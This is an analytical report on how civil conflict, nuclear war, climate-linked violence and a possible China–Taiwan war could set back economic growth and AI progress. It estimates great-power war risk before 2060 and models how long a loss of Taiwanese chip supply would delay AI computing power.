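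One reason is that the wars often start again. UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, estimates that a country in conflict has an 80% chance of still being in conflict a year later, which implies that conflicts last five years on average. Growth per person is 3 percentage points lower in each year of conflict, so an average conflict leaves income per person about 14% lower than it would have been (1 − 0.97⁵). After the fighting stops, it has a 25% chance of resuming within a year, and about half of countries relapse within eight years. Economists call this the conflict trap, because war makes a country poorer and poverty makes another war more likely.

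Balima and colleagues find that even in countries that stay at peace for at least five years, output regains only about half of what it lost. Soldiers and refugees return to work fairly soon, but capital and productivity recover more slowly. In the IMF's own growth model, the effect of destroyed capital fades, as in the table above, unless investors fear another war. That fear raises the return they demand and can deter investment for years after the fighting ends.

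Some countries do much better. In the five years after its war ended in 1995, Bosnia and Herzegovina's economy grew by 24.5% a year from a very low base, with aid worth about 20% of GDP. Few countries can count on that much aid, and none could if the donors were at war themselves.

### Adding conflict to the growth projections

The growth projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) leave out the conflict trap. Petrova and Hegre point out that in the OECD team's version, the Democratic Republic of the Congo becomes as rich as France by 2100, although decades of corruption and civil war had left it much poorer than Bangladesh by 2016.

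Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting economic growth in the shadow of armed conflict*, corrected these figures by first estimating how conflict and growth affect each other. They then simulated every country twice, once at peace and once with conflicts breaking out and ending at realistic rates, and subtracted the difference from the OECD's projection. This gives the 25% average loss of national income by 2100, which they find is largest in SSP3 and SSP4, where conflict is most common.

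A rough calculation gives almost the same result. Petrova and colleagues note that internal conflict affects 15 to 20% of countries in a typical year and usually costs each of them about 2% of income a year. At the midpoint of that range, the average country loses 0.175 × 2%, or 0.35% a year, which compounds to 25% over the 83 years from 2017 to 2100. By 2055 the loss would be about 12%. The loss to the world economy and AI would be far smaller, but hundreds of millions of people would be much poorer in the 2050s than in the standard projections.

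### Nuclear war

No war in these data resembles a large nuclear war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Hiroshima's centre recovered within about five years, but the rest of Japan could send food, workers and building materials, and American aid followed. After a war with hundreds or thousands of warheads, there might be no undamaged region able to help.

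Much of the harm could come from smoke. Burning cities produce soot, and if a fire is hot enough, the soot rises above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which makes them rise higher. They can spread around the world and block sunlight for years, which cools the ground, shortens growing seasons and reduces rainfall.

In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the famine that would follow a nuclear war. A small war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would reduce the calories from the world's crops by about 7% over the next five years. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would reduce them by about 90% at the worst point. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and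 more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and make only limited changes to how they farm and eat. Greater cooperation would save many people in the milder cases, but could hardly make up for a 90% loss.

Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 small warheads and found that most of the soot would stay low and wash out, with little effect on the climate. Robock and two colleagues replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel for a dense South Asian city and that the simulation had stopped too soon. In 2020, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the result depends heavily on the amount of fuel. Observations of smoke from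 large forest fires in Canada and Australia have since shown that sunlight can lift soot far into the stratosphere, but they don't settle how much soot burning cities would produce. The cooling could therefore be far weaker than the famine study assumes, especially after a small war, but the war would still directly destroy cities, ports and power grids.

The average from past wars can't fill this gap. Federle and colleagues' estimate implies that output falls by about 5% for every 1% of the population killed, wounded, missing or captured. At 30% casualties, the loss would be 150%, which is impossible. The estimate also assumes that most other countries remain intact trading partners, and its 12-year recovery is based on wars in which the world's harvests and most of its industry survived.

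GDP is a poor measure of the famine too. Farming makes up only about 4% of world output, so a simple calculation would put a 7% loss of crops at 0.3% of GDP, even if it starved hundreds of millions of people. In a large war, most of the lost output would come from the direct loss of industry. If the war halved world output and growth then resumed at 2.5% a year, recovery would take 28 years. After a war in the 2030s, output would not return to its earlier level until after 2058. AI would probably be set back by at least as long, because the war would hit the chip factories and power grids of several leading countries at once, and survivors would need the remaining electricity and engineers to keep people alive.

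## How likely is a major war before 2060, and do warming or AI change the odds?

The chance of a war between great powers before 2060 is probably between 20 and 35%. Great powers are the few states that can wage war far beyond their own region, today mainly the United States, China and Russia. Warming probably adds little to this chance. AI could add more, because a government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI may prefer to fight while it still can.

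### Turning a yearly risk into a chance by 2060

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that a war begins in a given year if none has begun yet. If h stays the same, the chance of getting through one year in peace is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The chance of war within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

At 1% a year over 30 years, this gives 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

| Yearly risk | Chance within 10 years | Chance from 2027 to 2059 |
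|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 10% | 28% |
| 2% | 18% | 49% |

A constant annual rate is misleading when the danger varies from year to year. Suppose the risk is 3% a year for ten years, while a dispute is at its height, and 0.3% a year after that. The chance of war by 2060 is then 31%, with 26 percentage points of that in the first ten years. A constant rate of 1.1% a year gives the same total but puts only 11 points in those years. The timing matters for AI because a war in the next ten years would come while most advanced chips are still made in one place.

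Wars also change the risk of later wars. The First World War helped cause the Second, which led to nuclear weapons and lasting alliances that may have made a third less likely.

### Is the peace since 1945 a trend or luck?

Great powers have not fought a full-scale war against each other since 1945, although Chinese and American soldiers fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined, helped by trade and stronger states. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's research summary, *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two "systemic" wars a century over the past five centuries, or a risk of 2% a year. At that rate, 70 years of peace would happen by luck 24% of the time (0.98^70), and the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would happen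 19% of the time. The peace would have to last about 150 years before luck became an implausible explanation, since a peace that long would happen by luck just under 5% of the time (0.98^150).

Pinker had put the chance of so long a peace at one in a thousand. His result differs from Braumoeller's mainly because they count different wars. If wars start at random, Pinker's figure implies that great powers used to fight each other about once every seven years, while Braumoeller's rate implies once every fifty. Pinker's count includes many limited wars between European monarchies from 1495 onwards, which are a poor guide to China and the United States. Braumoeller's count fits the kind of war that could stop AI, but it is based on about ten cases.

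Braumoeller also studied smaller clashes and found that, outside the world wars, states started conflicts four times as often by the end of the Cold War as in 1815, after which the rate fell by more than half (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019). A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, objects that Braumoeller misrepresents Pinker, saying that Pinker describes an uneven and reversible decline that came mostly after 1945.

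In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the deadliest wars have become rarer. He covered 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counted the deadliest quarter as large, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. Clauset then simulated thousands of histories in which the chance of a war being large never changes. Each keeps the real starting dates but gives every war a death toll drawn at random from the full list. In 62% of these histories, a stretch of at least 64 years had no more than five large wars, as 1940 to 2003 did. Long lulls are common because death tolls vary so widely, from 1,000 to more than 16 million, that a few huge wars dominate the record.

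Clauset's test shows that the postwar lull could be luck, but it is too weak to show that it was luck. Clauset estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century to stand out from chance, so the test would probably miss a real halving of the risk. The test also covers all states, and Clauset notes that more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset less war among European powers. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies by other researchers that do find a break around 1950 or 1965, though some of them also point to the 1830s, 1910 or 1994.

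If the risk has not changed, Clauset's simulations give a 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War, which works out at 17% from 2027 to 2059.

A forecaster can give weight to both views. Suppose the yearly risk of a great-power war either stayed at 2% after 1945 or fell to 0.5%, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. Leaving Korea aside, 81 years of peace had a 19% chance under the first view and a 67% chance under the second. Someone who began with even odds should now give the first view 23% and the second 77%. The chance of war before 2060 is then

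0.23 × 49% + 0.77 × 15% = 23%

Someone who began 80% sure that nothing had changed would get 33%, and someone who began 80% sure that the risk had fallen would get 17%.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters who consider current disputes tend to give higher figures. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2028 (casens, 2022). On a related Metaculus question, 90 forecasters gave a full-scale blockade of the island a 40% chance before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035. These figures imply a blockade risk of 12 to 13% each year.

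Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045. Respondents typically spent nine hours on the survey's questions. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters (PR Newswire, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). If the yearly risk stays constant, these estimates imply chances of about 8% and 1.6% from 2027 to 2059.

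The table sets these forecasts beside the older ones that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used in their derailment estimate.

| Event | Forecasters and date | Chance | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war by 2043 | Metaculus users, by 2023 | 45% | 2.9% |
| Deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years | Six superforecasters, by 2023 | 14% | 3.0% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 | Metaculus users, October 2025 | 12% | About 6% |
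| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan before 2035 | Metaculus users, November 2025 | 70% | About 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe before 2045 | Experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Nuclear catastrophe before 2045 | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |

An attack on Taiwan would become a great-power war only if the United States or another great power joined in, and a blockade might end without a battle. The third and fourth rows therefore do not give estimates of the risk of great-power war, though either event could hurt AI badly.

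Surveys that ask people what they expect produce more alarming numbers. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 447 strategists and foresight experts by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Seventy percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier. More than 40% expected a world war, and 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of a world war rose from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one would rise from zero to 100%. The increase from 50% to 70% does suggest that worry about Taiwan has grown.

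Another survey shows how readily experts call a conflict likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* reports that experts polled in November 2025 gave 28 of 30 scenarios at least an even chance in 2026. One of the 28 was a crisis between China and Taiwan, which is much less severe than an invasion. The experts rated an armed confrontation in the South China Sea unlikely.

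Analysts became less worried about a near-term invasion of Taiwan during 2026. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who thought in March that China's purge of its top commanders had ruled out an invasion for at least two years. In May the Economist Intelligence Unit still called an invasion unlikely, mainly because the United States might intervene. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) argued that Xi Jinping would probably hold back as long as Taiwan did not declare independence or cross China's other red lines.

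Forecasts decades ahead deserve less trust than forecasts for next year, because nobody has a record of accuracy at that range. But forecasters can consider the risk of a war over Taiwan, which a count of past wars leaves out. The estimate of 20 to 35% above is the historical range of 17 to 33%, raised a little to allow for this.

### Does warming make war more likely?

Drought and heat can ruin harvests, put people out of work and push them to move, and any of these might lead to fighting. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies, most of which compared places with themselves in hotter and cooler periods. They measured warming in standard deviations, which show how much a place's weather normally varies. Each standard deviation of extra heat or more extreme rainfall raised violence between groups by 14% and violence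 between individuals by 4%. They expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050, which would raise conflict between groups by 28 to 56% if the effect grew in proportion to the warming. Like the early projections of lost output, this extrapolation assumes that nobody adapts to lasting warming.

Buhaug and 25 colleagues replied in *One effect to rule them all?* (2014) that such reviews had selected their evidence unevenly, counted overlapping studies as independent, and averaged across very different kinds of weather and violence. *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers across the field mostly study places that are already violent and convenient to work in, such as Kenya and Sudan, rather than the places most exposed to climate change. Comparing a place with itself over time doesn't remove this bias. Heat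 may well lead to violence in a country with a weak government and old grievances, but studying such countries can't show what heat does in Portugal or Japan.

Researchers from both camps later took part in a joint assessment, *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), for which Mach and colleagues interviewed 11 experts, including Burke, Buhaug and the political scientist James Fearon. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence much more important. On average, they saw a 13% chance that 2 °C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance at 4 °C. The world will probably be near 2 °C by 2050, so a large increase by then is possible but unlikely, even for civil war.

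All these estimates concern violence within countries or between small groups. There is much less evidence about wars between states. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* shows experimentally that an unpredictable environment makes groups more united and better at acting together, and suggests that similar pressures might increase nationalism and attacks on neighbours. But a government deciding whether to attack a nuclear power is in a very different position from a small group in a laboratory. Warming could still worsen disputes over Himalayan rivers or Arctic sea routes. If it raised a yearly risk of great-power war from 1.0 to 1.1%, the chance of such a war from 2027 to 2059 would rise from 28 to 31%.

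### Why a state might attack before its rival's AI matures

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would win should prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why governments may fight instead. They may disagree about who would win, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it.

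One commitment problem arises when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, and A would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if B did. If war would do each side damage worth 0.05, A will accept no less than 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. B will let A have no more than 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, so no deal can hold. If the damage to each side would be 0.15, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 gives neither side a reason to attack.

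A fast change in power can have the same effect, and this is the case that matters most for AI. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning today, p′ its chance after the rival's AI matures, and c the cost of war to it. Let w be the share of the disputed value that comes before the shift in power. The rising state can offer everything until the shift, but afterwards it has no reason to leave the declining state more than that state could get by fighting, which is p′ − c. If a war would settle the dispute for good, the declining state does better by attacking now when

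p − c > w + (1 − w) × (p′ − c)

With p at 0.5, p′ at 0.2, c at 0.1 and w at 0.2, attacking is worth 0.40 to the declining state and peace at most 0.28. The rising state would promise more to avoid war, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was strong. If the losses from war, c, are 0.4 instead of 0.1, attacking is worth only 0.10, while peace is worth at least 0.20 because the declining state can always give in later without fighting.

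Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism can explain preventive wars, first strikes, and fights over things that affect future power. Taiwan's chip factories are arguably one of those things, because whoever can use them can more easily build advanced AI.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay from September 2025, argues that both of Fearon's causes apply before one state builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why an American promise not to abuse such power would be hard to believe. A state can normally back a promise with its reputation or with money, but neither may matter much to a state that has become dominant. Its leaders may also change, or want more once they can take it. Patell and Guest think rivals are easier to reassure when they are unsure whether AI can bring such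 dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether it would use the power against them.

Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be large enough to justify an attack. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile missiles and bombers at almost the same moment, without testing the plan in full. A near-perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because a rival could hide weapons in advance or smuggle them in. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. In the formula, nuclear weapons keep c high and let a state that has fallen behind protect what it values most.

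Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders may still attack because they fear a disarming strike, even if no AI could carry one out. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that the chance of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A war to keep a monopoly would start after one country had AGI, so it would delay the technology's spread more than its invention.

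Sabotaging a rival's AI projects would be less destructive than war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess the proposal and compare it to nuclear deterrence. Successful sabotage could set AI back by months or years with hardly any effect on world output. But if the victim retaliated, it could start the war it was meant to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats.

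### How AI could make war less likely

AI might reduce the other cause of war, disagreement about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff saw an even chance of victory. Better intelligence analysis might have warned the Russians. But Japan had good reason to hide its strengths, since its plans were less likely to work if Russia knew about them. AI could also help a state keep such secrets.

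In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is when nobody knows how close a rival is, so faster progress might make the world safer by shortening that period. Miles Brundage in effect replies that racing encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety, which creates new dangers. The commitment problem favours Brundage's side, because a fast shift in power leaves less time to bargain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt instead of trying to win the race or slow it. This would also reduce what an attacker could hope to gain.

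Shared dependence on Taiwanese chips probably gives China and the United States only a modest reason to avoid war. Trade was at a record high before the First World War. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reran an earlier study of trade and military disputes, with wars in place of disputes, and found no clear effect. The dependence is also becoming less equal. If American export controls keep the best chips out of China, losing the supply would hurt China less and American AI companies more.

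### How far each brake comes from outside

AI can hardly change the temperature by the 2050s, so forecasts for that decade can treat warming as an almost entirely external shock. Great-power war also seems nearly independent of warming, so a forecast for AI can usually treat heat and conflict separately. A forecast for the Sahel should treat them together, because civil war seems linked to warming.

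War and AI are harder to separate. Much of the risk of war over Taiwan has little to do with AI. The rest depends on how governments see the AI race, and it would be greatest just before one of them expects to win. If the race doubled a yearly risk of war of 0.8% during the last five years before transformative AI, the chance of war before 2060 would rise only from about 23% to 26%, but the chance of war in those five years would rise from about 4% to 8%.

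## What would a war over Taiwan do to AI computing power?

A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would nearly stop the growth of AI computing power until factories elsewhere replaced them. Installed chips would keep running, so AI services would continue. But the world's stock of AI computing power now more than doubles every year, and most forecasts of AI progress assume it will keep growing. Estimates of the time needed to replace Taiwan's output range from 20 months to well over a decade.

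### Chips, memory and packaging

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but pay TSMC to make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the advanced processors that AI requires at about 90%.

A processor is only one part of an AI chip. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies stacks of very fast memory, TSMC joins them to the processor in a process called advanced packaging, and contract manufacturers build the finished systems. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, so even a new supplier with a working factory would need about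 four months to deliver.

Taiwan's chip factories in turn depend on imports. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon. According to the Stimson Center, Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium. Taiwan also gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from natural gas, according to Epoch AI, and imports the gas by ship. China could therefore stop the factories without attacking them, by blocking these imports.

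### Factories outside Taiwan

In May 2026, TSMC was running one of its six planned plants in Arizona. By July, according to *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026), it had raised its American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion and planned 12 plants and a research centre there. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of its term.

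Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's plans support the claim, since they include 16 plants and more packaging in Taiwan (*TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US*, 2026). David Feith, a former White House official, also calls Taiwan irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and warns that permits could slow Taiwanese companies' factories in America (Fan, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, 2026).

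Processors made in an American plant also have to be packaged somewhere. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year deal with the packaging company Amkor to expand this work in the United States. TSMC is also investing in Japan and Germany, but its partners in the German plant (Bosch, Infineon and NXP) mainly sell chips for cars and industry.

Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can both make advanced processors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect production to shift to them and to TSMC's foreign plants after an invasion, but only over several years. Those factories would have no spare capacity. Engineers would have to adapt each design to a different manufacturing process, and new production lines turn out many faulty chips at first. South Korea, which makes much of the memory, would also be close to the fighting in most scenarios.

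### The Bloomberg scenarios

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost of five scenarios for relations across the Taiwan Strait over the next five years, in a report that Insurance Journal reprinted. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives Bloomberg's rating of how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | World output in first year | United States | China | Taiwan | Likelihood |
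|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −40% | Low |
| Full blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −12.5% | Very low |
| Higher tension | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | Not given | Medium |
| No change | None | None | None | None | Medium |
| Reconciliation | Not given | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain | Low |

The war would cost the world $10.6 trillion in a year, more than the pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. South Korea would lose 23% of its output, Japan 14.7%, the European Union 10.9%, India 8% and Britain 6.1%. Bloomberg called the chance of a blockade "very low", but Metaculus users put it at 70% before 2035.

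Bloomberg's economists estimated that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors and 31% for older ones. The first figure is lower than the 90% above, probably because it covers a broader class of processors and uses capacity from 2024. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips, and factories elsewhere would run short of materials. The economists assumed that products can't be finished without their chips, so output falls by the same percentage as the chip supply. Outside China, production of phones and other advanced electronics falls by 75% and production of cars, machinery and similar goods by 65%.

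Next they traced the effect on suppliers, such as steelmakers that sell to car factories, and estimated what closed ports and a complete halt to trade between the United States and China would cost. If an industry lost both chips and trade, they counted only the larger loss. Finally they added a financial shock similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. For South Korea, chips account for 15.5 of the 23 percentage points, trade for 6 and finance for 1.5.

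Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output. Even if all of them lost 75% of their production, the direct loss would be only 4%, so more than half of the 9.6% loss comes from suppliers, trade and finance. The pandemic supports the idea that a missing chip can stop a whole product. Collins and Erickson (2024) note in *Annexation of Taiwan* that chip output never fell during the pandemic but only lagged behind demand, yet carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021, about a tenth of a normal year's output.

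The estimate could be too high if companies hold large stockpiles of chips, or too low if they can't replace Taiwanese chips at all. If every chip-dependent industry stopped, the loss would exceed 15%. Bloomberg leaves out China's control of critical minerals and the possibility of a worse crash in AI shares than its model implies. It also assumes that neither side attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. The 40% figure for Taiwan itself is an assumption based on other modern wars.

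On its website Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would reduce world output by 2.8%, much less than Bloomberg estimates. But it puts Taiwan's own loss at nearly 40%, three times Bloomberg's figure.

The estimates' biggest limitation for AI is that they cover only one year. Bloomberg thinks a war might last a few months but uses a full year for simplicity. That may exaggerate the damage to shipping, which could resume soon after the fighting ended. But if the war destroyed the factories, chips would still be scarce in the second and third years, which the estimates omit. World output could recover most of its loss while AI companies were still waiting for chips.

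### How long would chips be scarce?

Recovery would be quickest after a blockade that left Taiwan's chip factories intact. Chip inventories around the world would run out within weeks, but exports could resume within months of the blockade ending, even from factories that had stood idle.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC if the factories were lost. The post doesn't give the assumptions behind that estimate. Matching TSMC's technology would be easier than matching its volume, so 20 months is best read as a lower limit.

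Collins and Erickson think new production lines would take at least two to three years even under a crash programme, and consider five years more realistic. The five years allow time to rebuild supplies of silicon wafers, specialised chemicals and rare gases, and to train replacements for the engineers who run Taiwan's plants. A shortage of machines could also slow the work. Yadav and Reason, in a report on how Taiwan might protect its chip industry, write that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines, and ASML could not replace so many quickly.

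The same post also cites a pessimistic prediction that world output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. For that to happen, the world would have to lose Taiwan's engineers and many suppliers as well as its factories, and have little success in rebuilding them elsewhere. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) also predicts that new sources of supply would take decades, but it is discussing Europe, which starts far behind the United States and South Korea.

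If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, recovery seems most likely to take three to five years. Fifteen years looks too long because Arizona already has a working plant, and 20 months looks too short if skilled staff are scarce.

### From lost chips to lost months

The power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the installed stock, set at 1 when the war begins, grew at the same rate, it would reach 2.5^(20/12), or 4.6, after 20 months on trend.

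A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year is adding new chips at a rate of ln(2.5), or 0.916 times its own size per year, at the moment the war begins. If supply then drops to a share s of that rate and stays there for T years,

stock = 1 + s × 0.916 × T

If s is one fifth and T is 20 months (1.67 years), the stock ends at 1 + 0.2 × 0.916 × 1.67, or 1.3, which is 72% below trend. On trend, the stock would have reached 1.3 after three and a half months, so computing power ends up about 16 months behind.

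| New supply during the shortage | Delay after 20 months | Delay after 3 years | Delay after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of prewar level | 12.6 months | 24.7 months | 44.4 months |
| A fifth | 16.5 months | 30.3 months | 51.5 months |
| A fifteenth | 18.7 months | 33.8 months | 56.5 months |

The length of the shortage matters far more than its depth. Keeping even half the old supply barely helps, because AI's growth depends on making more chips each year than the last. The bottom row roughly matches *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation in which American supply falls by a factor of 12 to 18. If supply fell to a fifth for 15 years, computing power would be 13.6 years behind.

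The delay that remains after the shortage depends on whether companies have kept building factories. In the example where supply falls to a fifth for 20 months, the delay slowly widens from 16 months to 20 if supply returns to its prewar level and only then starts growing, because the factories have lost 20 months of expansion. If supply jumps to where it would have been without the war, the delay shrinks to four months within a year and to less than two within two years, because the stock grows so fast that new chips soon make up most of it. A blockade that left the factories intact while expansion continued elsewhere could therefore delay AI very little in the long run.

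### Offsets

The example assumes that installed chips keep working. Epoch AI finds that leading chips are typically still training the most advanced models 3.9 years after their release, and companies would use them for longer in a shortage. If a fifth of the chips wore out each year, the stock would hardly grow and the 16-month delay would become nearly 20 months.

The companies that build the leading AI models could also rent or buy more of the existing chips, because most AI computing power probably goes to others, according to Epoch AI. In the amateur simulation, the American government gives the leading company its rivals' computers, which raises that company's computing power 2.5-fold. That would make up for a full year of lost growth, but only once, and it would leave less computing power for everyone else who uses AI.

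AI companies could outbid phone makers for new chips too. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced silicon wafers. If a war left 10% of wafer production intact and AI companies bought all of it, they would get 10/12, or 83%, of the wafers they had before. But they already used more than 90% of the advanced packaging and fast memory, so outbidding other buyers could increase their supply of these by only about a ninth. TSMC does most of its packaging in Taiwan, so the packaging capacity that survived elsewhere would limit how many AI chips could be made.

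Companies can expand packaging faster than chipmaking. According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. TSMC did this in peacetime with its own engineers, so rivals may not be able to match that pace during a war. Still, this growth makes a fall to a fifth look more likely than a fall to a fifteenth, at least after the first year.

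Better algorithms would further reduce the delay. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of fast AI progress, attributes about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more computing power. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, a 20-month shortage would still allow ten months' worth of progress from algorithms and nearly two from the few new chips, leaving AI's abilities about eight months behind instead of 16. This estimate is optimistic because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and will need more as AI takes over the research itself. Software also can't fully replace the chips needed to run AI across the economy, so a shortage would probably delay the spread of transformative AI more than its invention.

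Governments would probably pay for new chip factories and might fund AI as a weapon. But money can't speed up every step of building a factory, and private funding could collapse at the same time. American investors have invested heavily in AI, and many would pull out if companies couldn't get chips.

### Which side would gain?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive lead. The West has more to lose because the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%. The Chinese company Huawei, which lost access to TSMC through American export controls, already makes its chips through a separate supply chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

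But China also depends on Taiwan. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. According to the post on Taiwan war timelines, a war would almost certainly end American chip sales to China and lead to a crackdown on smuggling, so the United States might keep much of its lead.

The outcome depends on how long the shortage lasts and how fast China can expand production. Suppose the United States starts with 72 units of computing power and China with 10. American supply falls to a fifth, while China keeps only the half of its supply that it makes itself, but expands that half 2.5-fold a year. After 20 months the United States has 94 units and China 28, so the American lead has shrunk from a ratio of about seven to about three. China catches up after roughly three and a half years. If Chinese production grows by only 50%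 a year, the United States is still ahead after five years, by about 138 units to 85. China would have to achieve either growth rate during a war, possibly under blockade or attack.

China could gain computing power if it took TSMC's factories intact. In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson imagine China forcing Taiwan to hand over TSMC without a fight, which would give China nearly all the world's most advanced chips. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in about a third of recent war games on the AI race, China invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC's plants to gain computing power. This set Western companies back significantly, and it helped China in some games where it could restart production. War games show what players find plausible, but they can't establish whether China could actually run the plants.

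Yadav and Reason doubt that China could run TSMC's factories at the leading edge for long. The machines need constant attention from TSMC's and ASML's engineers, many of whom might leave or refuse to help, and ASML may not sell China its most advanced equipment. China could still train advanced AI on older chips, which Yadav and Reason estimate would cost at most 10 to 20 times as much. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects companies with their own factories, such as Intel, to gain from a war and companies that only design chips to lose heavily. The analyst also expects China to become self-sufficient in the long run.

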